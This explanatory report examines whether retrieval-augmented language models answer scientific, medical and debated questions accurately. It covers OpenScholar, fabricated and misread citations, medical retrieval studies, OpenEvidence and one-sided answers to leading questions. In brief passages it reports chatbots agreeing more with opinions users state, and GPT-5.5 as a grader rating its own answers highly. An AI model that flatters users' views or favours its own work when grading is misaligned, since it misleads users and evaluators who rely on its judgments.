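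OpenScholar beat GPT-4o, but GPT-4o could not search. The comparison with PaperQA2 is fairer, but still has problems. Asai and colleagues did not have PaperQA2's collection of papers, so they gave it freely available papers found by their own search and Semantic Scholar. On the 108 questions with written answers, PaperQA2 averaged 167 words, compared with 579 for OpenScholar-8B, which is a handicap if the scoring rewards background. PaperQA2's citations were about as good as OpenScholar-8B's in computer science and neuroscience, and better on the other two sets. OpenScholar-8B's clearest advantage was its cost of about a third of a cent per question, compared with between 30 cents and $2.30 for PaperQA2.

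Sixteen experts compared model answers with human-written ones for 108 questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for OpenScholar-8B, 70% for OpenScholar's GPT-4o version, and 32% for GPT-4o without retrieval. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% gave coverage as a reason for the preference and 9% mentioned the citations.

OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which could explain a preference for their coverage. To test this, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 answers from the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar to about the length of the human ones. The experts preferred the shortened answer or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length answers, so length was probably not the main reason. A more serious limitation is that the experts took about five minutes per comparison and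 did not have to check facts or citations, so their preferences show which answer looked more useful to them.

### Which parts earn the gain

The retrieved passages alone raised GPT-4o's correctness score by 7.4 points, and the rest of the pipeline added another 5.3. Asai and colleagues also removed one component at a time and reran the computer science questions.

| Version | Correctness (GPT-4o) | Citation F1 (GPT-4o) | Correctness (8B) | Citation F1 (8B) |
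|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Without the re-ranker | 52.4 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| Without self-criticism | 55.1 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Without the citation check | 55.6 | 30.6 | 49.3 | 44.0 |
| Without the extra training | – | – | 49.4 | 42.3 |

The re-ranker mattered most, especially for citations. Without it, citation F1 fell by 17 points for the GPT-4o version and 20 for the small one. This makes sense because a model can only cite well if it is given relevant passages. Iorsh and colleagues had the same problem with superconductivity papers, where the search often found the right paper but gave the model the wrong fragment.

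Self-criticism helped GPT-4o but not the small model, whose citations were slightly better without it. A weak model may not be able to find the faults in its draft, or may make the draft worse when it tries to fix them. The test had 100 questions and no margins of error, so differences of one or two points mean little.

Giving a model more passages does not make up for selecting them poorly. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B did better with ten passages than with five, but with more than ten, its answers were less correct and its citations were worse. After training, the same model handled up to 20.

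### Real papers, misread

To measure fabrication, Asai and colleagues had models answer from memory and list the titles of the papers they relied on, then checked whether those papers existed. GPT-4o invented 78–90% of them according to the press release, while the preprint gives 78.7% in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine. The Llama models did no better. The rates were this high partly because the models had to cite specialised and often recent work without looking anything up. In an earlier test by Walters and Wilder, cited in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), GPT-4 wrote short literature reviews on 42 topics and invented only 18% of its references.

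OpenScholar-8B invented no references. It cites passages by their number in the search results, and the program stores each passage's title and authors, so the model doesn't need to recall them. Connecting a model to a database is weaker protection because the model can still garble the details when it copies them, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out. *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024) warns that OpenScholar's model still sometimes cites a paper from memory that the search did not return. The public demo shows such citations without a link, which gives readers some clue that they did not come from the search.

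This mechanism does not ensure that a sentence agrees with the passage it cites. The press release describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as similar to that of human experts, which is true for the 108 questions with written answers, where both had an F1 of about 43. But with a score that low, there could be many mismatches between sentences and passages, even if the grader was too strict.

An example in the preprint appears to contain a serious error. The question was whether microcapsules can cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. The human expert wrote that particles of 10–100 nanometres work best and mentioned none larger than about 10 micrometres. OpenScholar with GPT-4o answered that alginate capsules of 100–200 micrometres can "effectively bypass" the barrier. Capsules of that size are at least a thousand times wider than the particles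 the expert recommended, and too wide to pass through a capillary. The cited paper is real, but it is about delivering gene products to the rodent brain, which researchers can do by placing capsules there directly. The answer's next example mentions transplantation into the brain. The paper therefore probably does not show that anything crossed the barrier from the blood.

The expert who compared the two answers preferred OpenScholar's because it listed several kinds of capsule, and gave it full marks for relevance and coverage. In another example, OpenScholar-8B compared two types of encoder and gave three different error figures for the older type on what it called the same dataset. The figures may have come from different versions of that type, but the answer did not explain this. The expert still gave it full marks in every category. Readers can expose a fabricated reference by looking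 up its title, but to catch either of these errors they would have to open the cited paper or already know the subject well.

### What an open-access store contains

OpenScholar's open-access store leaves out papers behind a paywall, though its other two searches may find their abstracts. Asai writes that this gap can significantly degrade answers in fields where paywalled papers are common. Superconductivity seems to be one of those fields, since publishers had to supply more than half of the superconductivity study's collection.

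Open access also doesn't guarantee peer review, since a paper can be free to read whether or not other specialists vetted it first. Asai and colleagues describe no filter for peer review, and one of the sites their web search covers is arXiv, where researchers post papers before review. This is useful in fast-moving fields, because the newest results appear there first. But OpenScholar then provides only part of the safeguard, because the reader can count on the source being a real research paper but not on a journal having accepted it. In some fields the open-access rule may even favour unreviewed work, if the preprint is free and the reviewed papers on the same subject are not.

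The papers the search finds are not always the ones a specialist would choose. Asai lists this among the system's limits. OpenScholar may cite a paper that mentions a method instead of the one that introduced it, and when asked about large models in robotics, it cited one with 307 million parameters at a time when the largest had 55 billion. Some experts in the comparison had the same complaint. Asked for recent experiments on the Casimir force, a tiny attraction between surfaces in a vacuum, OpenScholar described work from review papers of 2006 and 2009, and the expert called its examples outdated. The store used in the tests stopped at January 2023, but that does not explain a gap of more than ten years. The weight given to citation counts may be part of the reason.

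OpenScholar's question-answering work has since become part of Asta, a research assistant from the same institute, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, report that Asta searches about 108 million abstracts but the full text of only about 12 million papers, so for most papers it can't use the methods or detailed results. They also asked Asta the same ten questions twice, four days apart, and found that the lists of cited papers changed noticeably, so a reader who asks once gets only one of several possible selections from the literature.

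### Current models with search

GPT-4o is an old baseline. Turner (2026) notes in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* that nobody had compared OpenScholar with newer models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, or with commercial deep research agents, though other studies from 2026 show that newer systems still fabricate some citations.

In the most relevant study, *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked deep research agents to find the experiments behind a 2006 review of how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle, and to extract the measurements. The results varied markedly between agents, and most differed from the review's dataset. The agents either missed references or invented them. They may do better on other topics,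 since this one was narrow and many of its sources dated from the 1980s.

*BizSage* (2026) reports that three research agents rarely fabricated references. One had no fabricated references among 894, and the other two had five and two. But about 40% of the real papers that one of the agents cited came from unrelated fields, which a check for fabrication cannot detect.

Having a search tool does not guarantee such low rates. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on supplying references and found that between 14% and 95% were invalid, and turning on web search had no consistent effect. The difference is probably whether the system takes its references from the search results or writes them from memory even though it can search.

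AI answers can also include web addresses that don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links in answers from ten systems with search. They found that 3–13% had probably never existed, since they led nowhere and the Internet Archive had no copy. The two deep research agents had a higher combined rate than the ordinary search models. With three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4–9% of links did not work, though some of these were real pages that had gone offline. A citation to a real paper can also have a broken link, so these figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 78–90%. Giving the three newer models a tool for testing links reduced the share that failed to below 1%.

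A specialised store still seems to help newer models, at least when it covers the question. In *From Papers to Mechanisms*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K3, on 300 questions about flexible sensors made from conductive fibres. Model graders scored the answers. With a store built from 13,689 papers on the subject, the models scored on average 54.4 points higher for correctness than when they answered from memory, and 26.9 points higher than with web search. The design favoured the store, because the questions came from papers it covered and the web search could use at most four sources per question. Part of the gain may also come from how the store arranged its extracted evidence, by material, sensor, signal and use.

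Models misread papers less often than they used to, but they still do it. Romanov and colleagues also gave seven models the 18 troponin papers directly, with detailed instructions from an expert. GPT-5.5 reported 95.7% of the values and experimental conditions correctly, and the models' combined answers revealed several errors in the human-made dataset used as the answer key. The models almost always found the binding strength, but they identified which preparation of the protein it belonged to in only 80.7% of cases. An answer that attaches the correct number to the wrong preparation still comes with a genuine citation.

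## Medical questions: does retrieval make answers correct?

Experiments on medical questions show that retrieval does not reliably make answers more correct, and that it can make a strong model's answers worse. In medicine, misreading a genuine source can lead to the wrong treatment. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Doctors also have tools such as OpenEvidence, which answers from the medical literature and cites it. Feng, Patel and colleagues report in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) that American physicians send it more than a million questions a day.

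### A baseline without curated sources

An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 indicates how well chatbots do without a curated collection. In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok), with ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the 250 answers. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm.

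The experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. They consistently wrote with confidence and declined to answer only twice. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the references had a median completeness score of 40%, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate reference list.

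The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The audit is best read as a stress test of early 2025 chatbots. The researchers didn't test the same chatbots answering from chosen papers, so the audit can't show whether such papers would have helped.

Newer models seem to do better on ordinary questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested ChatGPT 5.5, Perplexity, Copilot, and Gemini 3.5 Flash on questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers, all from Copilot and Gemini, contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none was potentially harmful. References have improved less. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's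 references were fabricated, as were 10% to 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

### Whether the sources support the answer

Searching the web gives a model real pages to cite, but those pages may be unreliable. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 540 answers from Microsoft's Copilot about dietary supplements and disease. Of the 3,081 links, 61% led to unregulated medical sites such as blogs and personal articles. Only 27% led to sources that the researchers classed as verified, a generous category that included Wikipedia, news sites and the manufacturers of the products.

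The cited page may also fail to support the statement. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that splits an answer into statements and checks each one against the answer's sources. It was run on seven models and 800 common medical questions, producing about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Independent checks by doctors supported these findings.

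SourceCheckup measures whether a reader could verify an answer, not whether the answer is correct. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a third consideration, whether the source applies to the reader's situation. For example, a trial in young adults may fully support a statement about a drug but still be a poor basis for advising an 80-year-old.

### Search, selection and answer

Testing whether retrieval improves answers requires comparing the same model with and without it. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* and also traced where things went wrong. They used 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B answered each question twice, once without retrieval and once with the 16 best passages from a search.

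Kim and colleagues based their evaluation on "must-have statements", the individual facts that an adequate answer needs. They drew 1,924 of these from expert-written answers, using GPT-4o to choose the essential facts for the exam questions. Nine medical students compared every passage and citation with these statements. Nine residents and clinical fellows then judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them or whether it used retrieval.

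| Stage | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Passages found that contained a required fact | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Search | Questions for which no passage did | 31% | 31% |
| Selection | Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Selection | Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Answer | Answers free of factual errors, from memory | 68.0% | 39.5% |
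| Answer | Answers free of factual errors, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

The search was the first step to fail, because most of the passages it returned were useless for the question, even though its encoder was trained on searches of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Together, the 16 passages covered only 41% of the required facts. The search did worse on exam questions than on patients' questions, probably because exam questions describe a case and leave the reader to work out what is relevant. The finding that separates two diagnoses may not resemble the description of the patient.

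Both models then cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones and left at least half of the relevant ones uncited. They also added references that matched none of the passages. These made up 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's. In a manually checked sample of these extra references, 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's could not be traced to any existing work. If the sample is typical, more than a quarter of all Llama's references were untraceable, even though it had 16 real passages to cite. OpenScholar-8B avoided this because it cited passages by number, whereas GPT-4o and Llama wrote out their own reference lists.

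Accuracy also fell. GPT-4o's six-point drop is 12 answers out of 200, so chance could account for some of it, and the graders agreed only moderately on what was factual. But every other measure of the answers declined too. The share of individual statements that were factual fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama, and the share of required facts that the answers covered fell by 0.3 and 5.3 points, respectively. On all 308 exam questions in the collection that Kim and colleagues sampled from, Llama's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 45.8%.

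Under the study's definition of relevance, a passage that contradicted a must-have statement was irrelevant, while a retracted paper containing the right fact would have been relevant. The study therefore measures how well retrieval delivers the accepted answer and provides little information about disputed evidence.

### How a passage displaces correct knowledge

A language model writes from everything in its prompt, so a retrieved passage can override what the model learned in training. The passage may contain errors or irrelevant material. Even if it is accurate, it may be incomplete, and the model may follow it so closely that it leaves out facts it would otherwise have included.

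GPT-4o's answer about ibuprofen is an example of the first problem. It stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose and cited a pharmacokinetic study, which measures how the body absorbs and clears a drug. The researchers had chosen to give participants 400 mg, but they did not study which dose is safe. The model presented a detail of the experiment as advice. A reader who looked up the reference would find a real study with the right drug and number, and might well take that as confirmation.

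Searching a broad collection can also return passages on unrelated subjects. The collection in this study held 23.9 million PubMed articles, 18 textbooks and a large set of clinical guidelines, but also Wikipedia. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its answer.

Both models made more errors when they cited irrelevant passages. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 94.0% of its statements were factual, compared with 85.3% when it cited an irrelevant one. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, the stronger model (97.1% and 95.2%), which suggests that irrelevant passages misled it less.

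Omissions are harder to notice because an answer can read well without the missing fact. Kim and colleagues grouped the must-have statements by whether the search found evidence for them and whether the model cited it, then checked how often GPT-4o's answers included the same facts with and without retrieval. The shares in the second column are derived from how much of the required information the search found and how much the model cited.

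| Supporting passage | Share of required facts | Included from memory | Included with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 31% | 63.7% | 66.8% |
| Found but not cited | 10% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Not found | 59% | 58.1% | 56.4% |

Retrieval improved results for the facts in the first row by 3.1 points and worsened them for the other two groups by 4.4 and 1.7 points. Weighting each change by its share gives 0.31 × 3.1 − 0.10 × 4.4 − 0.59 × 1.7, a net loss of about half a point. This differs slightly from the reported 0.3 because the shares are averages per question, while the other columns pool all the facts. The search supplied too few well-supported facts for the gain on them to offset the losses. Llama lost far more where the search had found nothing. It included 46.7% of those facts from memory and only 39.4% with retrieval.

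### Filtering and better search

One objection is that this system was crude. It searched once, using the question as written, and gave the model everything it retrieved. OpenScholar, by comparison, used a re-ranker, which contributed more to its results than any other component. Kim and colleagues tested a fix for each of the two failures they had found.

In the first repair, the model answers the question from memory, and the program then searches with the model's reasoning instead of the original question. If the reasoning names a disease, the search can look for it even if the question never mentions it. The second repair is a filter, a small model trained on 3,200 of the experts' judgments to decide whether a passage contains evidence needed to answer the question. It checks the top 256 passages and removes those without such evidence. If none are left, the answering model relies on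 memory.

The researchers tested the repaired system on new material, including 2,374 questions from five medical collections and 1,278 published cases from the JAMA journals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Questions: memory | Questions: plain retrieval | Questions: repaired | Cases: memory | Cases: plain retrieval | Cases: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
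| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

All nine models tested did better with the repairs than with plain retrieval. For the small Llama model on the question collections, the filter alone added 3.9 points to its accuracy from memory, the new queries alone added 4.8, and the two together added 6.6. Only GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, the two models most accurate from memory, did no better with repaired retrieval than with none. Plain retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the JAMA cases by five points, and the repairs recovered four of them. Its remaining loss on the question collections was small enough to be due to chance.

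A strong model probably knows most of what these collections test, so good passages add little, and bad ones can still mislead it. The result may therefore partly reflect the questions, which cover settled knowledge. Retrieval can help more with a guideline issued last month or a hospital's own protocol, which no model can have learned in training, but the study did not test those. It also did not test systems that search repeatedly and adjust their searches based on what they read, as many current products do.

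Even after the repairs, experts who examined 27 of the JAMA cases found that 36% of the passages cited by the small Llama model were irrelevant. The search found nothing relevant in six cases, compared with five before the repairs. One failure shows how searching with the model's own reasoning can produce citations for a wrong first guess. The model's reasoning pointed to parvovirus in a sick child, so the search returned evidence about parvovirus and none for the correct diagnosis, a tick-borne infection called ehrlichiosis.

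Removing Wikipedia would probably not be a simpler repair. The researchers tried several narrower collections with the two Llama models, and only the full mixture improved results on every type of question. When they restricted the system to textbooks, guidelines and a clinical reference work, accuracy on the JAMA cases fell below what the models achieved without retrieval. This weakens the case for a curated collection, since these are about the most carefully vetted sources in medicine. The likely reason is that the JAMA cases are often unusual, and a small collection is less likely to contain the passage needed to answer them.

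### OpenEvidence against general models

That study did not cover commercial tools such as OpenEvidence, and the evidence on them is contested. The difference between OpenEvidence and general models seemed clear to the physicians who graded answers for *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024). One wrote that Claude almost always invented the "perfect" study for the question, and another that OpenEvidence was essentially free of hallucinations. General models have since gained web search, and two comparisons from 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

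Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published their study in *Nature Medicine* in June. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the dispute that followed. Three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a rival built on a widely used clinical reference. The first part of the study used 500 questions from two public benchmarks, and three AI models graded the answers. Peer reviewers objected that general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians and had physicians grade the answers. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed found this part the most compelling.

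Feng and colleagues found the opposite result with 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Graders saw two unlabelled answers to a question in their own specialty and chose the better one, or called them equal, on each of five criteria. The main measure was the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. All three general models could search the web.

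| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the physicians' questions | A workplace version of ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| Task | Score each answer separately | Choose between two answers |
| Interests | OpenEvidence alleges that the authors wanted to build a competing product | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the graders |
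| Rated higher | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the kind of tool that physicians had been using when they asked the questions performed best. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may ask the two kinds of tool different questions, and OpenEvidence's developers have presumably tuned it to the questions it receives. When the same graders compared answers to questions from a public benchmark, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points.

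Both studies have conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence says Oermann's group asked for access to its system to power an in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the authors disclosed their interests as the journal requires. The other study's authors do not work for OpenEvidence, and they fixed the statistical analysis in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings. But the company emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed it, and about half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. Graders without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers, but by a smaller margin.

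The ratings are also opinions that weren't checked against an answer key. Graders took a median of about two minutes per comparison, long enough to notice an obvious mistake but not to look up a trial. Length mattered too, since every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one 83% of the time. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for source quality, but the graders in that analysis saw the answers without their citations. They must have judged the sources by what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. Results were broadly similar in a second group that did see the citations.

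The same data cast some doubt on AI graders, which Oermann and colleagues used for their first 500 questions. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians on the best system, but not on the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly. Combining the three models did not help, since their joint ranking had about zero correlation with the physicians' ranking.

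Neither comparison isolates the effect of the literature, because OpenEvidence differs from the general models in its underlying model, instructions and layout as well as its sources. Separating these effects would require testing OpenEvidence with its collection switched off, as Kim and colleagues did with their models. Only the company could easily do that.

### From answers to decisions

Better answers do not necessarily lead to better decisions. As evidence, Kim and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without a language model. The trial tested AI assistance in general, not answers from a curated collection.

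Some mistakes come from the user, who supplies the question. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, readers diagnosed brain scans with help from Perplexity, which listed an average of 13 sources per response, 72% of them journal articles. It still made false statements in 11.5% of the 113 cases analysed, mostly about what a disease looks like on a scan. In 9.2% of the cases, the readers had given it wrong or inaccurate information. Tests that start from a fixed, well-written question miss these user errors, and a better collection of sources would not prevent them.

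Data on patients are even scarcer. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference works and doubts that anyone expects a reference work to change outcomes. He looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and uses a general model for a second opinion on tricky cases.

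## Debated questions: one-sided answers and requests for balance

The medical tests mostly used questions with an accepted answer. On disputed questions, search assistants often give only the side that the question's wording favours. When asked for balance, models answering from memory covered more points of view, but models answering from one-sided documents changed much less.

### What deep research agents do unasked

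In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine search assistants, including five deep research agents. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine contributed 135 questions. The other 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and their wording leans towards one side. One example is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

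A model grader, GPT-5, split each answer into statements and set aside filler such as introductions. For the debate questions, it labelled each statement as for, against or neutral towards the view in the question, and rated how confident the answer sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then built two tables for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One table records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it.

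They compared the two to calculate citation accuracy, also called citation precision, and the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.

An answer to a debate question counts as one-sided if it has no statements supporting one of the sides. A one-sided answer counts as overconfident if it also has the top confidence rating.

The next table gives results for the five agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. The first two columns of figures cover only the debate questions.

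| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 142 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 53 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 30 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 24 |
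| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 37 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 35 |

GPT-5's agent did best, but more than half of its answers to debate questions were one-sided, even though they averaged 142 statements and one statement for the other side would have been enough to pass. Longer answers have more chances to pass, which may explain part of its lead. But length can't explain the whole ranking, since Perplexity's answers were shorter than Copilot's and were one-sided much less often.

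An answer can sound cautious and still be one-sided. Copilot's agent almost never included both sides, but none of its answers counted as overconfident because the grader never gave the one-sided ones the top confidence rating. Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions, and over 90% of its answers sounded very confident. Perplexity's deep research agent was overconfident less than 6% of the time but still one-sided 63% of the time, so it differed from the ordinary search much more in tone than in content.

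The figures on sources should be read with some caution. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give a range of 40–80% for the agents' citation accuracy, but the lower end comes from Gemini, whose score is 40.3% in their text and 50.3% in their table. They also report that 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements were unsupported, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. At that rate, only about one answer in six contained a supported relevant statement. Yet Perplexity's answers averaged about six citations, and at 58% accuracy, three or four of them should have supported the statements they were attached to. Averaging over answers of different lengths may explain some of this gap, but probably not all.

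The grader adds further uncertainty. Its ratings correlated only moderately with people's on whether a source backs a statement (0.62), and somewhat better on how confident an answer sounds (0.72). Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report no such check on the "for" and "against" labels, which determine whether an answer counts as one-sided.

### The effect of a leading question

A person who asks "why should we ban bottled water?" is asking for one side of the argument, and may only want material for a speech. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's agent why we should not ban it, the answer was that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, and that plastic waste rose at a university that had banned it because students bought other bottled drinks. This is a reasonable response to the question, but the researchers object that a user who sees only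 one of the two answers may never learn how strong the other case is. They did not repeat the questions in neutral wording, so their figures apply to leading questions and probably overstate the problem for neutral ones.

*DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) requires a good answer to a debatable question to give informative and credible accounts of several perspectives and to tell the reader that people disagree. The study put 1,000 questions, such as "Does birth order influence personality traits?", to 12 models from 2024 without hinting that the answers were in dispute. GPT-4o acknowledged a dispute in 95% of its answers, and the weakest model did so in 72%. These figures are not directly comparable with the audit's, because an answer can mention a dispute and then argue for only one side. But they suggest that models usually recognise a debated question when its wording doesn't steer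 them.

Users can therefore get better answers by rewording their questions. According to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chatbots were more likely to agree with an opinion when the user stated it than when the user asked about it, and rephrasing statements as questions reduced this bias by 24%. Rephrasing is not enough, however, if the question still assumes the answer, as "Why should we ban bottled water?" does.

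### When the evidence favours one side

An answer can rightly leave out the other side when there is little to say for it. A good answer to whether vaccines cause autism, for example, would argue only that they don't. Many ProCon questions are about policy, where values matter as well as evidence, and it is usually reasonable to expect both sides. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did not check whether answers were right, and their rule for one-sidedness does not take the evidence into account. An answer to the question about alternative energy would count as one-sided whether it argued only that the premise is false or only defended it.

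A better measure would also penalise an answer for including views that nobody can defend. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests two scores for this. *H* is the set of viewpoints that people support or regard as defensible, and *M* is the set the model presents.

- Coverage = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|, the share of defensible viewpoints that the answer includes.
- Validity = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M*|, the share of the answer's viewpoints that are defensible.

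Coverage and validity treat viewpoints much as recall and precision treat citations. Suppose specialists take two explanations of an effect seriously. An answer that gives both, along with two fringe theories, has 100% coverage but only 50% validity. An answer that gives just one of the serious explanations has 50% coverage and 100% validity. Deciding what belongs in *H* is difficult because specialists and the general public might draw up very different lists.

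The requirements in *DebateQA* carry the same risk. Xu and colleagues warn that a model could score well on a question about climate change by listing many views, and that a reader might think they are all equally valid. Training a model to acknowledge disputes more often could also make it treat settled facts as open.

### Claims that meet conflicting evidence

Another way to measure balance is to compare an answer with the disagreements in its own sources. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, point out that the usual factual checks miss these disagreements because they treat a claim as supported if any document backs it, even if others contradict it. For example, Perplexity answered "Should we all get vaccinated?" with a firm yes, though some pages it had found described exceptions such as severe allergies.

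The method breaks an answer into separate claims. A language model then compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting, contradictory or irrelevant. A claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of such claims, and lower is better. In the researchers' example, four of an answer's six claims have conflicting evidence, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. If a claim needed only one supporting document to pass, the same answer would get a perfect mark, because each of its claims has at least one.

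A second score reflects how lopsided the disagreement is. Each claim's score is the number of documents that contradict it divided by the number that either support or contradict it, and the answer's score is the average over its claims. The six-claim answer scores 0.38. Another answer makes only one claim, that IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, is not fundamentally more secure than the older IPv4. One document supports this and five contradict it, so the first score is 1 and the second is 5/6, or 0.83.

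An answer can improve its score by qualifying its claims. A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of the claim, so pages for and against vaccinating everyone can both support a sentence that recommends vaccination with exceptions. This is fair to careful writers, but an answer can also score well by hedging throughout and never saying which side has the better evidence. At least one test built on contradictory biomedical studies penalises hedging instead.

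The score also gives every document equal weight. If a search returns one conspiracy website alongside nine good sources, the score can count that website as "conflicting evidence" against a firm and correct sentence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting documents by reliability.

The conflict-finding step works fairly well. Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 93% of 2,293 test cases correctly. It found 90% of the conflicts and correctly identified 98% of the cases without one. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the test data.

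### What a request for balance changes

Liu and colleagues used the score to test prompts on 100 contested questions. For each question, they gave a model conflicting passages from the web and had it write a three-paragraph report on the question's main subject. The plain prompt did not mention disagreement. The balanced prompt included instructions to be cautious, consider all perspectives and acknowledge conflicts. The most detailed prompt added rules, such as attributing information to particular documents and avoiding definite claims unless several documents agreed. The table gives the share of claims that had conflicting evidence.

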